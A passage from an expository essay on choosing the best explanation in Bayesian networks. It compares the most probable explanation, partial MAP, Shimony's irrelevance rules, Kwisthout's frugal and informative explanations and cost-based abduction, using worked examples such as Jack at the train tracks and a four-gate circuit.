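"Ill, home" is still the right answer for anyone who has to name both Mr. Smith's health and his exact location, and who gets credit only if both are right. Out of 10,000 such vacations, Mr. Smith survives 9,400 on average. He is ill and at home in 1,440 of these, but healthy and on a given trail in only about 71. However, a person who answers "ill, home" will be wrong about his health in 7,920 of the 9,400 cases, and few people who ask about Mr. Smith's health want the best guess at his health and location together.

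A posterior is the product of the prior and the explanatory power, and the split changes only the prior. All the trails are equally safe for a healthy man, so survival is as probable given "healthy, on trail 37" as given "healthy, hiking", and both have an explanatory power of 0.99 / 0.94 = 1.05. But the prior of "healthy, on trail 37" is 100 times smaller. "Ill, home" has an explanatory power of 0.96, so survival made it slightly less probable.

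Chajewska and Halpern's ordering handles a finer description somewhat better than the MPE because it compares explanatory power and prior separately. When hiking is a single value, "healthy, hiking" scores higher than "ill, home" on both. When hiking is split into 100 trails, "healthy, on trail 37" has the higher explanatory power but the lower prior, so the ordering no longer favors the right explanation, but it doesn't favor the wrong one either.

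### Adding a variable

A modeller can get the same effect by adding a variable instead of splitting an existing value. Poole and Provan (1990), in *What Is an Optimal Diagnosis?*, describe a patient whose symptoms suggest either flu or yellow fever, with flu more likely. The modeller then adds a variable for where the patient was at a particular time two weeks earlier, and divides the world into places with equal prior probability. One place might be Africa, and another the space above the most northerly floor tile in the patient's office.

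Poole and Provan give no numbers, so the numbers here are invented. Given the symptoms, flu has a posterior of 0.90 and yellow fever 0.10. There are 20 places. Flu is equally common in all of them, but almost everyone with yellow fever caught it in Africa.

| Posterior of the world | Africa | Each of the other 19 places | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.90 |
| Yellow fever | 0.095 | 0.0003 | 0.10 |

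The MPE is now "yellow fever, Africa", at 0.095, even though no one has learned anything new about the patient and flu is still nine times as probable as yellow fever. In the formula above, the largest share is 0.05 for flu and 0.95 for yellow fever. The MPE therefore favours a disease whose victims were nearly all in one place over one that people catch anywhere.

Adding a variable that is independent of everything else in the model doesn't change which disease appears in the most probable explanation. If the new variable were the result of rolling a die, every world would divide into six equal parts, so the flu and yellow fever worlds would shrink by the same factor and flu would stay ahead. Poole and Provan argue that the danger comes from variables that have some connection with the disease, and a large knowledge base contains many of these. Discarding the patient's whereabouts as irrelevant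 would also be wrong, since a doctor who suspects yellow fever should ask about them.

### Continuous variables

A variable such as walking speed can be split into infinitely many values. As Chajewska and Halpern note, each world may then have probability zero, so ranking worlds by probability leaves them all tied. The usual substitute is to choose the value with the highest *probability density*, the amount of probability per unit of the scale, but which value that is depends on the scale.

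Suppose that the posterior density of a hiker's speed $v$, in kilometres per hour, is proportional to $v^6e^{-2v}$ (an invented example). It peaks at 3 km/h. At that speed, a 12-kilometre trail takes four hours. Now describe the same hiker by the time $t=12/v$ that the trail takes. So that every range of times has the same probability as the matching range of speeds, we have to multiply the density by the rate at which speed changes with time:

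$$p(t)=p(v)\left|\frac{dv}{dt}\right|=p(v)\,\frac{v^2}{12}.$$

The result is proportional to $v^8e^{-2v}$, which peaks at 4 km/h. The most probable time is therefore three hours, the time it takes at a walking speed of 4 km/h, even though the most probable speed is 3 km/h.

The peak moves because equal steps in speed aren't equal steps in time. Speeding up from 3 to 4 km/h saves an hour, but speeding up from 4 to 5 km/h saves only 36 minutes. On the time scale, fast hikers fall within a shorter interval, which raises their density. Choosing a scale has the same effect as choosing how finely to divide each part of the range.

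*Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* (2023) makes a more extreme change of scale by replacing a quantity $\theta$ with $(\theta-\theta_0)^3$ for some fixed $\theta_0$. The cube hardly changes when $\theta$ is near $\theta_0$, so the new scale packs a lot of probability into a tiny interval there, and the density becomes infinite at that point. Anyone can therefore put the peak at any value where the original density isn't zero. *Relative belief inferences from decision theory* (2024) calls this dependence on scale "very unnatural", because there is typically no good reason to prefer one scale to another.

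*Measuring Statistical Evidence* (2024) treats the problem as less serious, because it goes away once someone divides the range into meaningful intervals. This does restore ordinary probabilities, but someone again has to choose the intervals, and intervals of equal time are not intervals of equal speed. *Parametrization invariant interpretation of priors and posteriors* (2021) proposes measuring density against a notion of volume that doesn't depend on the scale, so the peak stays in the same place. *Invariant Bayesian estimation on manifolds* applies an estimate of this kind to the spread of a bell curve centred on zero. The ordinary peak depends on how one expresses the spread, but the invariant estimate is always the value that makes the data most probable, so in this example the repair leads back to choosing by likelihood.

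### Summing out the details

For discrete variables, the obvious remedy is the partial MAP, which sums out the details before maximizing. In Pearl's example, the only target is health, so the eight vacations, at 0.1 each, again add up to 0.8. In the yellow fever example, the probabilities for the 20 places add up to 0.90 for flu.

For Mr. Smith, with 100 trails and health as the only target, the sums given survival are

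$$\text{healthy: } 0.0792+100\times 0.007128=0.792,$$
$$\text{ill: } 0.1440+100\times 0.00004=0.148.$$

Dividing by 0.94 gives 0.84 and 0.16, the same as in the model with one value for hiking. The partial MAP is "healthy" in both models.

Computing the MPE and then ignoring the location, which is called projecting the MPE, gives the wrong answer about his health when he survives and there are 100 trails. The MPE given survival is then "ill, home", so its projection onto health is "ill". Projection drops the location only after the most probable world has been chosen, whereas the partial MAP sums over the locations before comparing, which is a harder computation. The two methods agree about his death, for which both give "ill", and about his survival if hiking is one value, so someone who tested projection on those cases could easily conclude that it was safe.

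Summing out a variable can also hide how much the answer depends on it. *Motivating explanations in Bayesian networks using MAP-independence* (2022) proposes checking whether the partial MAP would stay the same whichever value of the missing variable was observed. If so, the partial MAP is *MAP-independent* of that variable. "Ill", as the explanation of Mr. Smith's death, passes this check because the probability that he was ill is 0.95 if he died at home and 0.83 if he died on a hike. "Healthy", as the explanation of his survival, fails because learning that he had stayed at home would lower the probability of good health from 0.84 to 0.35. A program that answers "healthy" should ideally mention this dependence.

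### Choosing the targets and their grain

Summing out a variable protects only against splits in that variable. Suppose a travel insurer wants to know where the surviving Mr. Smith spent his vacation, so location is the target. If hiking is one value, the partial MAP is "hiking", at 0.76. If each of 100 trails is a separate value, the partial MAP is "home", at 0.24, because each trail has less than 0.01. Similarly, a partial MAP over diseases will still change when somebody splits hepatitis in two. Someone has to choose both the targets and their *grain*, meaning how finely each variable divides the possibilities.

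One could add a coarser variable with the values "home" and "hiking" and make it the target. Chajewska and Halpern consider this for their four-coin example, where a variable for the type of coin would do better than one for the individual coin. But they have no principled way to decide when to add such a variable.

Yuan and colleagues favour the generalized Bayes factor, which measures how much the evidence raises a hypothesis's odds and lets a program leave target variables out of an explanation. For survival, its answer is "healthy" in both models, with a score of 1.34. For death, its answer is "ill, hiking" when hiking is one value, with a score of 36. With 100 trails, the answer is "ill", with a score of 26, because "ill" together with any one trail scores only about 15. This change is much milder than the change in the MPE, because the second answer is only less specific than the first.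 Yuan and colleagues defend it by arguing that a particular trail, with its tiny probability, is an unimportant detail. The choice of trail is unimportant, but hiking itself raises an ill man's risk of dying from 0.10 to 0.90. The finer model has no single value for "hiking", so the program leaves out the hike along with the trail.

Pearl argued that the right level of detail depends on practical concerns. Dividing "I am healthy" into separate vacation plans makes sense for someone whose travel agent is pressing them to pay for a ticket, but not for someone who mainly wants to know whether they are ill. Pearl also imagines one disease with ten equally likely courses and a rival disease with only one. A doctor should compare the two diseases first if the ten courses call for nearly the same treatment, but should compare the courses from the start if their treatments differ drastically and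 any mistake could be devastating. Pearl concluded that accepting the MPE is justified only for "small worlds" that "a fairly astute decision maker" has prepared in advance. This is a large concession, because a person must decide which distinctions matter before the program starts.

Poole and Provan go further and argue that nobody can define the best diagnosis without knowing what it is for. If a computer with four circuit boards breaks down and must be running again quickly, the useful diagnosis is which board to replace. If there is plenty of time and boards are expensive, it may be worth finding the faulty component. If two diagnoses lead to the same action, there is no point in telling them apart. This gives a clear rule for choosing how detailed a diagnosis should be when somebody has a decision to make and can say what the outcomes are worth. It is much less useful for answering a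 relative who asks why Mr. Smith died, and Poole and Provan acknowledge that their approach has trouble giving people an understandable answer to "what is wrong?" Shimony instead looked for rules that would let a program work out from the model which details to leave unspecified.

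## Which details may be left out, shown with a man found at the train tracks

A program that decides for itself which details to leave unspecified needs some limit on what it may leave out. Without a limit, ranking by posterior probability favours leaving out everything. For any two statements $x$ and $y$,

$$P(x\mid e)\ge P(x\text{ and }y\mid e),$$

because $x$ is true in every world where both are true. For the coughing patient, "A and not B" has a posterior of 0.686 and "A" has 0.71. The empty explanation, which gives no variable a value, has a posterior of 1, so nothing can beat it. Chajewska and Halpern see this as the reason why Pearl insisted on complete worlds, and why Shimony and others allowed only certain kinds of partial explanation.

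In purely logical abduction, entailment limits how much an explanation can leave out. *Complexity of Faceted Explanations in Propositional Abduction* (2025) defines an explanation as a set of hypotheses that, together with background knowledge, entails the observation. If too many hypotheses are dropped, the rest no longer entail it. An explanation is minimal if no smaller part of it is still an explanation, and a hypothesis is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal explanation. Posterior probability doesn't limit omissions in this way, because a hypothesis can have a high posterior without making the observation certain or even likely.

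The partial MAP avoids the problem by giving every candidate the same targets, but someone has to choose those targets, and this is still the usual practice. *Probably Approximately Correct Maximum A Posteriori Inference* (2026), for example, is about computing the answer efficiently and takes as given which variables the user is asking about and which to sum out.

### Jack at the tracks

In Shimony's 1993 test case, someone finds Jack at the train tracks. Either Jack meant to go there or someone kidnapped him, and a kidnapping is 50 times less probable beforehand. If he meant to go, he could have used any of 99 equally likely methods, such as walking or taking a bus. The variable for the method also has a 100th value, "none", for cases where Jack didn't want to go or something stopped him.

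Let $p$ be the prior probability that Jack meant to go to the tracks. For simplicity, assume that every method works, that a kidnapper always takes him there, and that the chance that he both meant to go and was kidnapped is negligible.

| Candidate | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Meant to go, by any method | $p$ | 0.980 |
| Meant to go, by one particular method | $p/99$ | 0.0099 |
| Kidnapping | $p/50$ | 0.0196 |

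The probability that Jack meant to go is 98%, but the MPE is the kidnapping, because it is about twice as probable as any single world in which he went by choice. As with Mr. Smith's trails, the 98% is split among many worlds. Any number of methods above 50 would also make the kidnapping the MPE.

The partial MAP gives the right answer if the intention is the only target. Shimony notes that simply keeping the values that are very probable on their own also works here. But choosing the most likely value of each variable separately fails. The most likely method is "none", at 0.0196, so the answer would be that Jack meant to go, nobody kidnapped him, and he got there by no method.

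### Leaving out what makes no difference

The kidnapping still comes first for Jack under Pearl's rule, which allows only causal ancestors of the observations in an explanation. The rule would exclude a cold that he caught while standing at the tracks, but not the method, which is a direct cause of his being there.

Shimony's own rule uses statistical independence. An explanation may leave variables without values if, for every variable $v$ that does have a value, the unassigned ancestors make no difference to the probability of that value:

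$$P(v\mid a,u)=P(v\mid a)\quad\text{for every setting }u.$$

Here $a$ is the set of values that the explanation assigns to ancestors of $v$, and $u$ is a setting of the ancestors it leaves out. The explanandum always has a value, so it has to pass the test too. This rules out the empty explanation whenever the explanandum depends on anything in the model. The best explanation is the most probable assignment that passes.

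*Algorithms for Irrelevance-Based Partial MAPs* (Shimony 2013, first presented at a conference in 1991) gives an example with four possible causes of one effect. The effect has probability 0.9 if at least one cause is present and 0.1 if none is. If the first cause is present, the other three make no difference, so the explanation can leave them out. They do matter if the first cause is absent. The test for what can be left out therefore depends on the values in the explanation. This makes it more permissive than ordinary conditional independence, which would require the other causes to be irrelevant whether the first is present or absent.

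This repairs the explanation of Mr. Smith's survival, because a healthy man is equally safe everywhere and his location can be left out. For Jack, it shortens the wrong explanation. After a kidnapping, he is at the tracks whatever the value of the method variable, so "someone kidnapped Jack" passes on its own, with a prior of $p/50$. "Jack meant to go" must also specify the method, because without a kidnapping he is at the tracks if the method is walking but not if it is "none". An explanation that includes his intention therefore has a prior of at most $p/99$, as in "Jack meant to go and walked".

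The test compares the explanandum's probability across all values of a variable, even very improbable ones. The problem comes from the value "none", which hardly ever occurs when Jack intends to go.

Chajewska and Halpern object that the explanations are also too long. A variable with parents depends on them, so at least one parent must have a value, then at least one of that parent's parents, and so on. The explanation must therefore include a full path from each observed variable to a root, a variable without parents.

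This can change the answer as well as lengthen it. Suppose a modeller adds 60 possible reasons for Jack's trips to the tracks, each accounting for an equal share of them. An explanation by intention must now include one of these reasons, so its prior is at most $p/60$, even if there is only one way to travel. That is less than the $p/50$ for a kidnapping. The more detail the model contains about why Jack travels, the less probable an explanation by intention becomes relative to a kidnapping, unless someone adds similar detail about kidnappers.

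### Allowing small differences

Exact independence is fragile. If a healthy Mr. Smith survived with probability 0.99 at home and 0.98 on a trail, his location would have to go back into the explanation. Even if two probabilities are equal in reality, estimates of them from data will almost never be exactly equal. Shimony therefore introduced a tolerance $\delta$ between 0 and 1 and required only that

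$$\min_u P(v\mid a,u)\ge(1-\delta)\max_u P(v\mid a,u).$$

With $\delta=0$ this is the exact rule. With $\delta=0.02$, survival probabilities of 0.98 and 0.99 count as equal. With $\delta=1$ every assignment passes, and the rule again selects the empty explanation.

No useful tolerance solves the problem in Jack's case. If nobody kidnapped him, the probability that he is at the tracks is 1 for each of the 99 methods and 0 for "none", so the inequality holds only for $\delta=1$. Shimony concedes that the right $\delta$ isn't obvious and suggests setting it separately for each variable, perhaps based on sampling error or the prior probabilities of the parents. Using the priors might reduce the influence of a nearly impossible value such as "none", but Shimony doesn't work this out.

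### Allowing "one of these"

Letting a variable take a set of values solves the problem in Jack's case. The explanation can then be "Jack meant to go and used one of the 99 methods", which has a prior of $p$, 50 times that of the kidnapping.

Shimony puts two restrictions on these sets. One is that all the values in a set must give the same probability to whatever depends on them. The 99 methods meet this condition, but the full set of 100 does not, because it includes "none". Without this restriction, the program would choose the widest set for every variable, which amounts to the empty explanation.

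The second restriction is that a set must correspond to a concept the system already has. Shimony takes this idea from a story-understanding program called WIMP, which could group "supermarket shopping" and "liquor-store shopping" under "shopping". If the concepts form a strict hierarchy, there are at most 200 sets for 100 values, instead of about $10^{30}$. Shimony also considers dropping this restriction, because people may form concepts by grouping things whose differences don't matter, but leaves the question open.

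Chajewska and Halpern find the requirement of equal probabilities too strict. If the two heads-biased coins in their four-coin example land heads with probability 0.9 and 0.8, three heads in a row have a probability of 0.73 with the first and 0.51 with the second, so the rule forbids the explanation "it was a heads-biased coin". They think the right repair is to allow "or" only between alternatives that work by the same causal mechanism, not to tolerate small differences in probability. For example, they regard "tourists left a campfire burning or the brush was overgrown" as two explanations of a forest fire, not one.

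This distinction is sensible but hard to apply to Jack. Walking and taking a bus are different mechanisms if we are describing how a body moves, but the same mechanism if we are describing how someone carries out a plan. Chajewska and Halpern leave how to tell mechanisms apart to later research.

Shimony admits that even the version with sets is unstable. Suppose each method has a slightly different chance of getting Jack to the tracks, all between 0.99 and 1. No two methods can now share a set, and the kidnapping ranks first again. The same would happen with the 60 reasons for going if some led to the intention more reliably than others.

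A partial repair can also produce an odd explanation. If walking and running both always work, and the system has the concept "on foot", then "Jack meant to go and went on foot" has a prior of $2p/99$, slightly higher than that of the kidnapping. The program's explanation would include the right intention but add a detail with a posterior of only 2%. Shimony expects that one could combine sets with a tolerance. That would handle differences of 1%, but a single unreliable method, such as hitchhiking, could still keep the full set from passing.

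### Choosing the details before or after ranking

Henrion and Druzdzel's scenario trees fix the level of detail before the scenarios are ranked. As Chajewska and Halpern describe the approach, someone supplies a tree in which each path is a scenario, and a scenario doesn't have to mention every variable in the model. The program reports how the best scenario differs from the other probable ones.

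The scenario "Jack meant to go" has a posterior of 0.98 if the tree ends there, but if the tree branches further into 99 methods, the kidnapping ranks first. The approach can give concise and readable explanations, but it relies on the person who draws the tree to know where to stop.

In *Simplifying Explanations in Bayesian Belief Networks* (2001), Luis de Campos, José Gámez and Serafín Moral shorten explanations after ranking them. Their program finds the $k$ most probable explanations, where the user sets $k$. It then removes variables from each as long as the shorter version accounts for the observations equally well.

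For Jack, a list of two explanations would contain the kidnapping and one of the methods, say walking. Given that he meant to go, he is certain to be at the tracks whether or not we add that he walked, so we can leave out the walking. If the program then recomputes the posteriors of the shortened explanations, "Jack meant to go" comes first at 0.98. This test succeeds where the independence test failed because the likelihood weights each method by its probability, and "none" has probability zero once Jack means to go.

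However, the right explanation has to be on the list. With $k=1$, the list contains only the kidnapping. If ten rare mishaps were each slightly more probable than any one method, a list of ten would contain only mishaps.

### Trading probability for detail

"The patient is ill" may have a probability of 0.95 and "the patient has pneumonia" only 0.8, but a doctor needs the second explanation. The first may be enough for a manager who only wants to know why someone is away from work. Kwisthout's *Most Inforbable Explanations*, whose title combines "informative" and "probable", therefore makes the amount of detail part of the problem. It treats an explanation as a set of worlds, which is more informative if it contains fewer of them. An explanation should be probable, informative and short to describe.

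In one of Kwisthout's examples, a patient has only chronic bronchitis with probability 0.48, only emphysema with probability 0.37, and both with probability 0.10. None of these worlds is convincing alone, but their probabilities add up to 0.95, and the term "COPD" covers all three. In another example, chronic bronchitis is nearly certain, but two kinds of pneumonia are also possible. The best answer is then "chronic bronchitis, and maybe also pneumonia", which covers four worlds with a total probability of 0.94.

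Jack's case shows why the short description matters. The smallest set of worlds with a total probability above 0.9 consists of the kidnapping and 89 of the 99 methods, which is absurd as an explanation. Describing it also takes a long list, whereas "Jack meant to go" covers 99 worlds in one phrase.

The user still has to decide how much probability is enough and how many worlds are too many. The limit on worlds depends on how finely the model divides things, since "Jack meant to go" would be a single world if the model had only one method. This is less serious than the MPE's sensitivity, because splitting a value leaves the broad explanation available, but a fixed limit on the number of worlds could still exclude it.

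### Most frugal explanations

Kwisthout (2014), in *Most Frugal Explanations in Bayesian Networks*, uses relevance to save computation. The target variables are fixed here. The program sums over the other variables that someone considers relevant and tries different settings of the rest. The *most frugal explanation* is the one that is most probable in the largest number of those settings. The program can try a random sample of the settings instead of all of them.

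Each setting counts once, no matter how good or bad the explanation is in that setting, so the result can differ from the partial MAP. In Kwisthout's example, a supposedly irrelevant variable has three equally likely values.

| Hypothesis | First value | Second value | Third value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| $h_2$ | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| $h_3$ | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

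The partial MAP is $h_2$, which has the highest average. The most frugal explanation is $h_1$, which ranks first in two of the three columns.

If we treat Jack's method as irrelevant, the intention ranks first for 99 values of the method and the kidnapping for one. The answer is right, but because there are many methods, not because the intention is probable. If the same variable also listed 200 vehicles that a kidnapper might use, the kidnapping would rank first for most values, even though it would be no more probable. Splitting a hypothesis into many cases makes it more likely to be chosen here, which is the opposite of the effect in the MPE.

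Kwisthout measures a variable's relevance as the fraction of all settings of the other non-target variables in which changing this variable would change the best explanation. Computing this fraction exactly is itself hard, so in practice people have to estimate it.

Kwisthout tested the method on 100 random networks with 40 variables each, and obtained results for 91. When the program treated all the non-target variables as irrelevant, its explanation had on average 66% of the probability of the true partial MAP. Summing over the five most relevant variables raised this to 82%, and summing over those with a relevance above 0.25, about 15 of the 30, raised it to 91%. Including the rest of the relevant variables added almost nothing. These results support frugal explanations as an approximation to the partial MAP, so any problem with the choice of targets affects both.

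### What a further observation could change

Kwisthout later proposed MAP-independence, discussed earlier in the example of Mr. Smith's vacation. It also takes the targets as given. Under this definition, a variable is irrelevant if observing it couldn't change the answer, even if it would change the probabilities.

In *Motivating explanations in Bayesian networks using MAP-independence*, Kwisthout gives an example that we can read as a machine with one possibly faulty component. The component is normal with probability 0.6. A hypothesis has probability 0.6 if the component is normal and 0.3 if it is faulty. Its overall probability is therefore 0.48, so the best answer is that it is false. If we then find that the component is normal, as expected, the probability rises to 0.6 and the best answer becomes that the hypothesis is true.

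For Jack, the answer "he meant to go" depends on the method, because learning that he used no method would point to a kidnapping. The answer may also depend on variables that Pearl's rule excludes. For example, a ransom note wouldn't cause Jack to be at the tracks, but finding one could change the answer. Valero-Leal, Bielza and colleagues (2023) point out more generally, in *Efficient search for relevance explanations using MAP-independence in Bayesian networks*, that unobserved effects of a hypothesis can be relevant even though a program can ignore them when computing the answer. We therefore need different rules about what to leave out when explaining an observation and when deciding what to check next.

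Variables can also matter only in combination. In another of Kwisthout's examples, a hypothesis has a probability below 0.5 when only one of two variables is known, whatever its value, but 0.6 when both are known to be true. Valero-Leal and colleagues point out that sorting variables into relevant and irrelevant ones may therefore not work. They instead search for the smallest sets of variables that could jointly change the answer. In *Relevance for Robust Bayesian Network MAP-Explanations*, Renooij (2022) proposes showing users such sets so that they can see how robust an explanation is.

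The number of settings to check doubles with each yes-or-no variable added to a set, so searching large sets takes a lot of computation. The criterion is also strict. Valero-Leal and colleagues took a network about car insurance, fixed five facts about a driver, and examined each of the other 22 variables. For 19 of them, the variable's most likely value could be changed jointly by the variables closest to it in the network. A program that reported every possible change would often produce long reports.

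Less strict, graded versions of MAP-independence measure either the total probability of the settings that would leave the answer unchanged or the proportion of such settings. For how Jack travelled, these are 0.98 and 0.99, so observing it could change the answer but probably wouldn't. When Kwisthout proposed MAP-independence, nobody had yet tested in a working decision-support system whether it helps people understand the system's advice.

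## One circuit, several rival diagnoses

Poole and Provan use one small circuit to show that several reasonable definitions of a diagnosis disagree. The circuit has four gates, A, B, C and D, which should all be open, but any of them can short and let current through. Current flows through the circuit if A is shorted, or if B is shorted together with C, D or both. The gates fail independently, with prior probabilities of 0.016 for A, 0.1 for B, 0.15 for C and 0.1 for D. The explanandum is an engineer's finding that current is flowing. The variables and their possible values stay fixed, so the disagreements come only from the definitions.

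The gates have 16 possible settings. Current can't flow if every gate is sound, if only B, only C or only D is shorted, or if only C and D are. The observation rules out these five settings and leaves eleven.

| Shorted gates (the rest are sound) | Prior of the setting | Posterior of the setting |
|---|---|---|
| B, C | 0.01328 | 0.340 |
| A | 0.01102 | 0.282 |
| B, D | 0.00836 | 0.214 |
| A, C | 0.00194 | 0.050 |
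| B, C, D | 0.00148 | 0.038 |
| A, B | 0.00122 | 0.031 |
| A, D | 0.00122 | 0.031 |
| A, B, C | 0.00022 | 0.006 |
| A, C, D | 0.00022 | 0.006 |
| A, B, D | 0.00014 | 0.003 |
| A, B, C, D | 0.00002 | 0.001 |
| Total | 0.0391 | 1 |

The MPE, with probability 0.34, is that gates B and C are shorted and the other two are sound. The next most probable explanation, at 0.28, is that only A is shorted.

All eleven settings make the current certain, so each has a likelihood of 1 and their priors alone determine the ranking, as in the coin example. The current still matters, because it rules out the setting in which all four gates are sound, which was by far the most probable beforehand (0.68). But "only B and C" was already more probable than "only A" before anyone looked at the circuit.

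The MPE can't be an impossible setting, because it is chosen only from settings consistent with the observation. Taking the likelier state of each gate separately leads to that serious mistake here. The posterior probability of being shorted is 0.409 for A, 0.632 for B, 0.439 for C and 0.292 for D, so the result is "only B is shorted", one of the five impossible settings.

### Four definitions of a diagnosis

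Besides the MPE, Poole and Provan consider definitions from earlier diagnostic programs. One allows only a single fault. Another selects the individual fault with the highest posterior, as the medical programs MEDAS and INTERNIST did. A third, from logic-based diagnosis, considers sets of faults that are enough to produce the observation but would not be if any fault were removed. Here these sets are A alone, B with C, and B with D, and the most probable of them is chosen.

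| Definition | Diagnosis | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Single fault | Only A is shorted | 0.282 |
| Most probable individual fault | B is shorted | 0.632 |
| MPE | B and C are shorted, A and D are sound | 0.340 |
| Most probable smallest sufficient set | A is shorted | 0.409 |

Under the single-fault definition, the diagnosis would be A regardless of the priors, because no other gate can carry the current alone. The definition's weakness is that it considers only single faults, while the true state may involve several, and here it does with probability 0.72. What counts as one fault also depends on how the system is described. A broken power supply, for example, may count as several faults if its parts are described separately.

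"B is shorted" is the most probable fault in any single gate, but it doesn't explain the current. If all we knew was that B was shorted, the probability of current would be only 0.25. The definition also has to be limited to faults. Otherwise, the most probable statement about a single gate is "D is sound", at 0.708, which doesn't help explain why current is flowing.

The smallest sufficient sets rank A first, at 0.409 against 0.383 for B and C, whereas the MPE ranks B and C first. The rankings differ because the MPE also includes the states of gates that play no part in the explanation. The probability of "only A" is the prior for A being shorted, 0.016, multiplied by the probability that B, C and D are all sound, 0.69. The probability of "only B and C" is the prior for both being shorted, 0.015, multiplied by the probability that A and D are sound, 0.89. In this mild case of overspecification,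 A loses its lead because C and the other gates fail fairly often, even though their state makes no difference once A is shorted.

The smallest sufficient sets have a similar problem. The probability that the current came through B, whether by C or by D, is 0.60, well above the 0.41 for A. But the definition splits this possibility into two sets, B with C and B with D, and each ranks below A.

### Costs and logical proofs

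Many programs for logic-based abduction rank explanations by cost instead of probability. Each assumption has a cost, and the best explanation is the one with the lowest total cost, as formally defined in *Propositional Abduction with Implicit Hitting Sets* (2016).

*A linear constraint satisfaction approach to cost-based abduction* (Santos, 1994) gives an example in which John finds his friend Mary's house dark and quiet. Assuming that nobody is home has a cost of 7 and explains why the lights, television and radio are all off. Assuming a blackout explains the same things but has a cost of 10. Assuming that there is nothing good on television has a cost of 6, and that the radio is playing bad songs a cost of 3, but these leave the darkness unexplained. The lowest-cost explanation is that nobody is home.

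In such an example the costs are just numbers that someone has chosen. Charniak and Shimony (1990), in *Probabilistic Semantics for Cost Based Abduction*, gave them a meaning in terms of probability, and proved that finding the cheapest proof is then equivalent to finding the most probable assignment in a Bayesian network. The connection is the logarithm. If the cost of an assumption is the negative logarithm of its prior probability, then adding the costs of independent assumptions amounts to multiplying their probabilities:

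$$-\ln P(h_1\text{ and }h_2)=-\ln P(h_1)-\ln P(h_2).$$

The explanation with the highest prior therefore has the lowest cost. In the circuit, the cost of a short is 4.14 for A, 2.30 for B, 1.90 for C and 2.30 for D. The costs of the three sufficient sets are 4.14 for A alone, 4.20 for B with C, and 4.61 for B with D, so A has the lowest cost.

This calculation leaves out the cost of assuming that gates are sound. Including it adds 0.37 to "only A", for assuming that B, C and D are sound, and brings the total to 4.51. It adds just 0.12 to "only B and C", for assuming that A and D are sound, and brings the total to 4.32, which is now the lowest. The first calculation gives the most probable smallest sufficient set, and the second gives the MPE. A program that ranks diagnoses by cost has to either count sound gates or leave them out, even if its designer never mentions probability.

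If every fault carries the same penalty and sound gates carry none, the best explanation is the one with the fewest faults, which is again A. *Abductive Logic Programs with Penalization* shows this for a computer network, where the best explanation is the smallest set of machines that, if offline, would account for what the user sees. An earlier version, *Abduction with Penalization in Logic Programming*, instead prefers the set of machines with the greatest product of failure probabilities.

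If assuming a fault's absence has a cost, the lowest-cost explanation may even include a fault that isn't needed to explain the observations. Santos (2013), in *On the Generation of Alternative Explanations with Implications for Belief Revision*, describes a set of disorders that already accounts for all of a patient's symptoms, and a further disorder so common that assuming its absence costs more than assuming its presence. Adding the common disorder therefore lowers the explanation's total cost. The MPE can likewise include an unneeded fault.

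David Poole's probabilistic Horn abduction combines the logic and the probabilities. A Horn clause is a rule in which one or more conditions, joined by "and", imply a single conclusion. Three such rules describe the circuit: A implies current, B and C imply current, and B and D imply current. Poole (2013) points out in *Representing Bayesian Networks within Probabilistic Horn Abduction* that because an explanation implies the observation, its posterior is its prior divided by a constant.

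Few diseases guarantee their symptoms, so in medicine the rules need an extra assumption. A cold doesn't imply sneezing, but "Harry has a cold, and the cold caused sneezing" does. With the earlier numbers for Harry, this explanation has a prior of 0.08 × 0.9 = 0.072. The likelihood of sneezing given a cold has become the prior of the extra assumption, so ranking by prior still takes the likelihood into account, just as the prior of a world did in the coin example.

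The answer can also depend on how the modeller writes the rules. The posteriors of the circuit's three sufficient sets add up to 1.05, because A can be shorted at the same time as B and C. Poole requires that no two explanations be true together, so that adding them up gives correct probabilities. If the modeller starts with the rule for A and adds "A is sound" to the rules about B, A has a prior of 0.0160 and "B and C are shorted, A is sound" has 0.0148, so A ranks first. If the modeller starts with the rules about B instead, "B and C are shorted" keeps its full 0.0150, while A's share splits into "A is shorted, B is sound", at 0.0144, and a small remainder. B and C then rank first, although the circuit and the priors are the same.

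In *Probabilistic Horn abduction and Bayesian networks*, Poole (1992) admits that the most likely explanation is biased towards whichever rule comes first, and thinks this problem affects every approach that looks for the most likely diagnosis. Poole avoids the problem by attaching no importance to the top explanation and using the explanations only to compute the probabilities of particular statements, but this means giving up on choosing an explanation.

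### Choosing a repair

Poole and Provan apply their view that the best diagnosis depends on its purpose to three repair problems on the same circuit.

In the simplest one, a repairer gains \$1 for fixing a shorted gate and loses \$1 for fixing a sound one. Leaving a gate alone costs nothing. If a gate is shorted with posterior probability $p$, the expected gain from fixing it is

$$p-(1-p)=2p-1.$$

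This is about 26 cents for B and negative for the other gates, so the repairer should fix only B, even though "only B is shorted" is an impossible diagnosis. The repairer knows that something else is wrong too, but no other gate is likely enough to be faulty to justify the risk of fixing it.

Now suppose that leaving a shorted gate in place costs \$10. Fixing a gate is then worthwhile if $2p-1>-10p$, that is, if $p>1/12$. All four gates are above this threshold, even D at 0.292, so the repairer should fix all of them.

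In the last problem, B and C can be fixed separately, but the repairs to A and D interact in a complicated way. The repairer needs the joint probabilities for A and D: 0.041 that both are shorted, 0.368 that A is but D is not, 0.251 that D is but A is not, and 0.340 that neither is. None of the four definitions selects this pair of gates.

A repairer may also simply want to stop the current. Fixing A alone stops it with probability 0.40, fixing B alone stops it with probability 0.59, and fixing both always stops it. But the probability that both gates are shorted is just 0.04, so someone who used the most probable diagnosis to look for the best repair would be unlikely to find it.

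Poole and Provan compare this with a deer that sees something move nearby. It runs without working out what moved, because it might get eaten in the meantime. If the deer is in no danger, it can look more closely.

The argument is convincing for repairs, but the probabilities are still just as important, because every number in these examples is a sum of rows from the table of eleven settings. The costs and benefits determine which rows to add. But the dollar amounts don't help an engineer who only wants to know why current is flowing.

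### Most relevant explanation

Yuan and colleagues proposed a method in 2011 that tries to explain an observation without using costs. A person chooses the target variables, here the four gates, but an explanation may give values to any number of them from one to all four. The circuit has 80 such candidates, since each gate can be shorted, sound or left out, and the empty explanation doesn't count. The *most relevant explanation* is the candidate $x$ with the highest *generalized Bayes factor*, which is its posterior odds divided by its prior odds:

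$$GBF(x,e)=\frac{P(x\mid e)\,/\,P(\text{not }x\mid e)}{P(x)\,/\,P(\text{not }x)}=\frac{P(e\mid x)}{P(e\mid \text{not }x)}.$$

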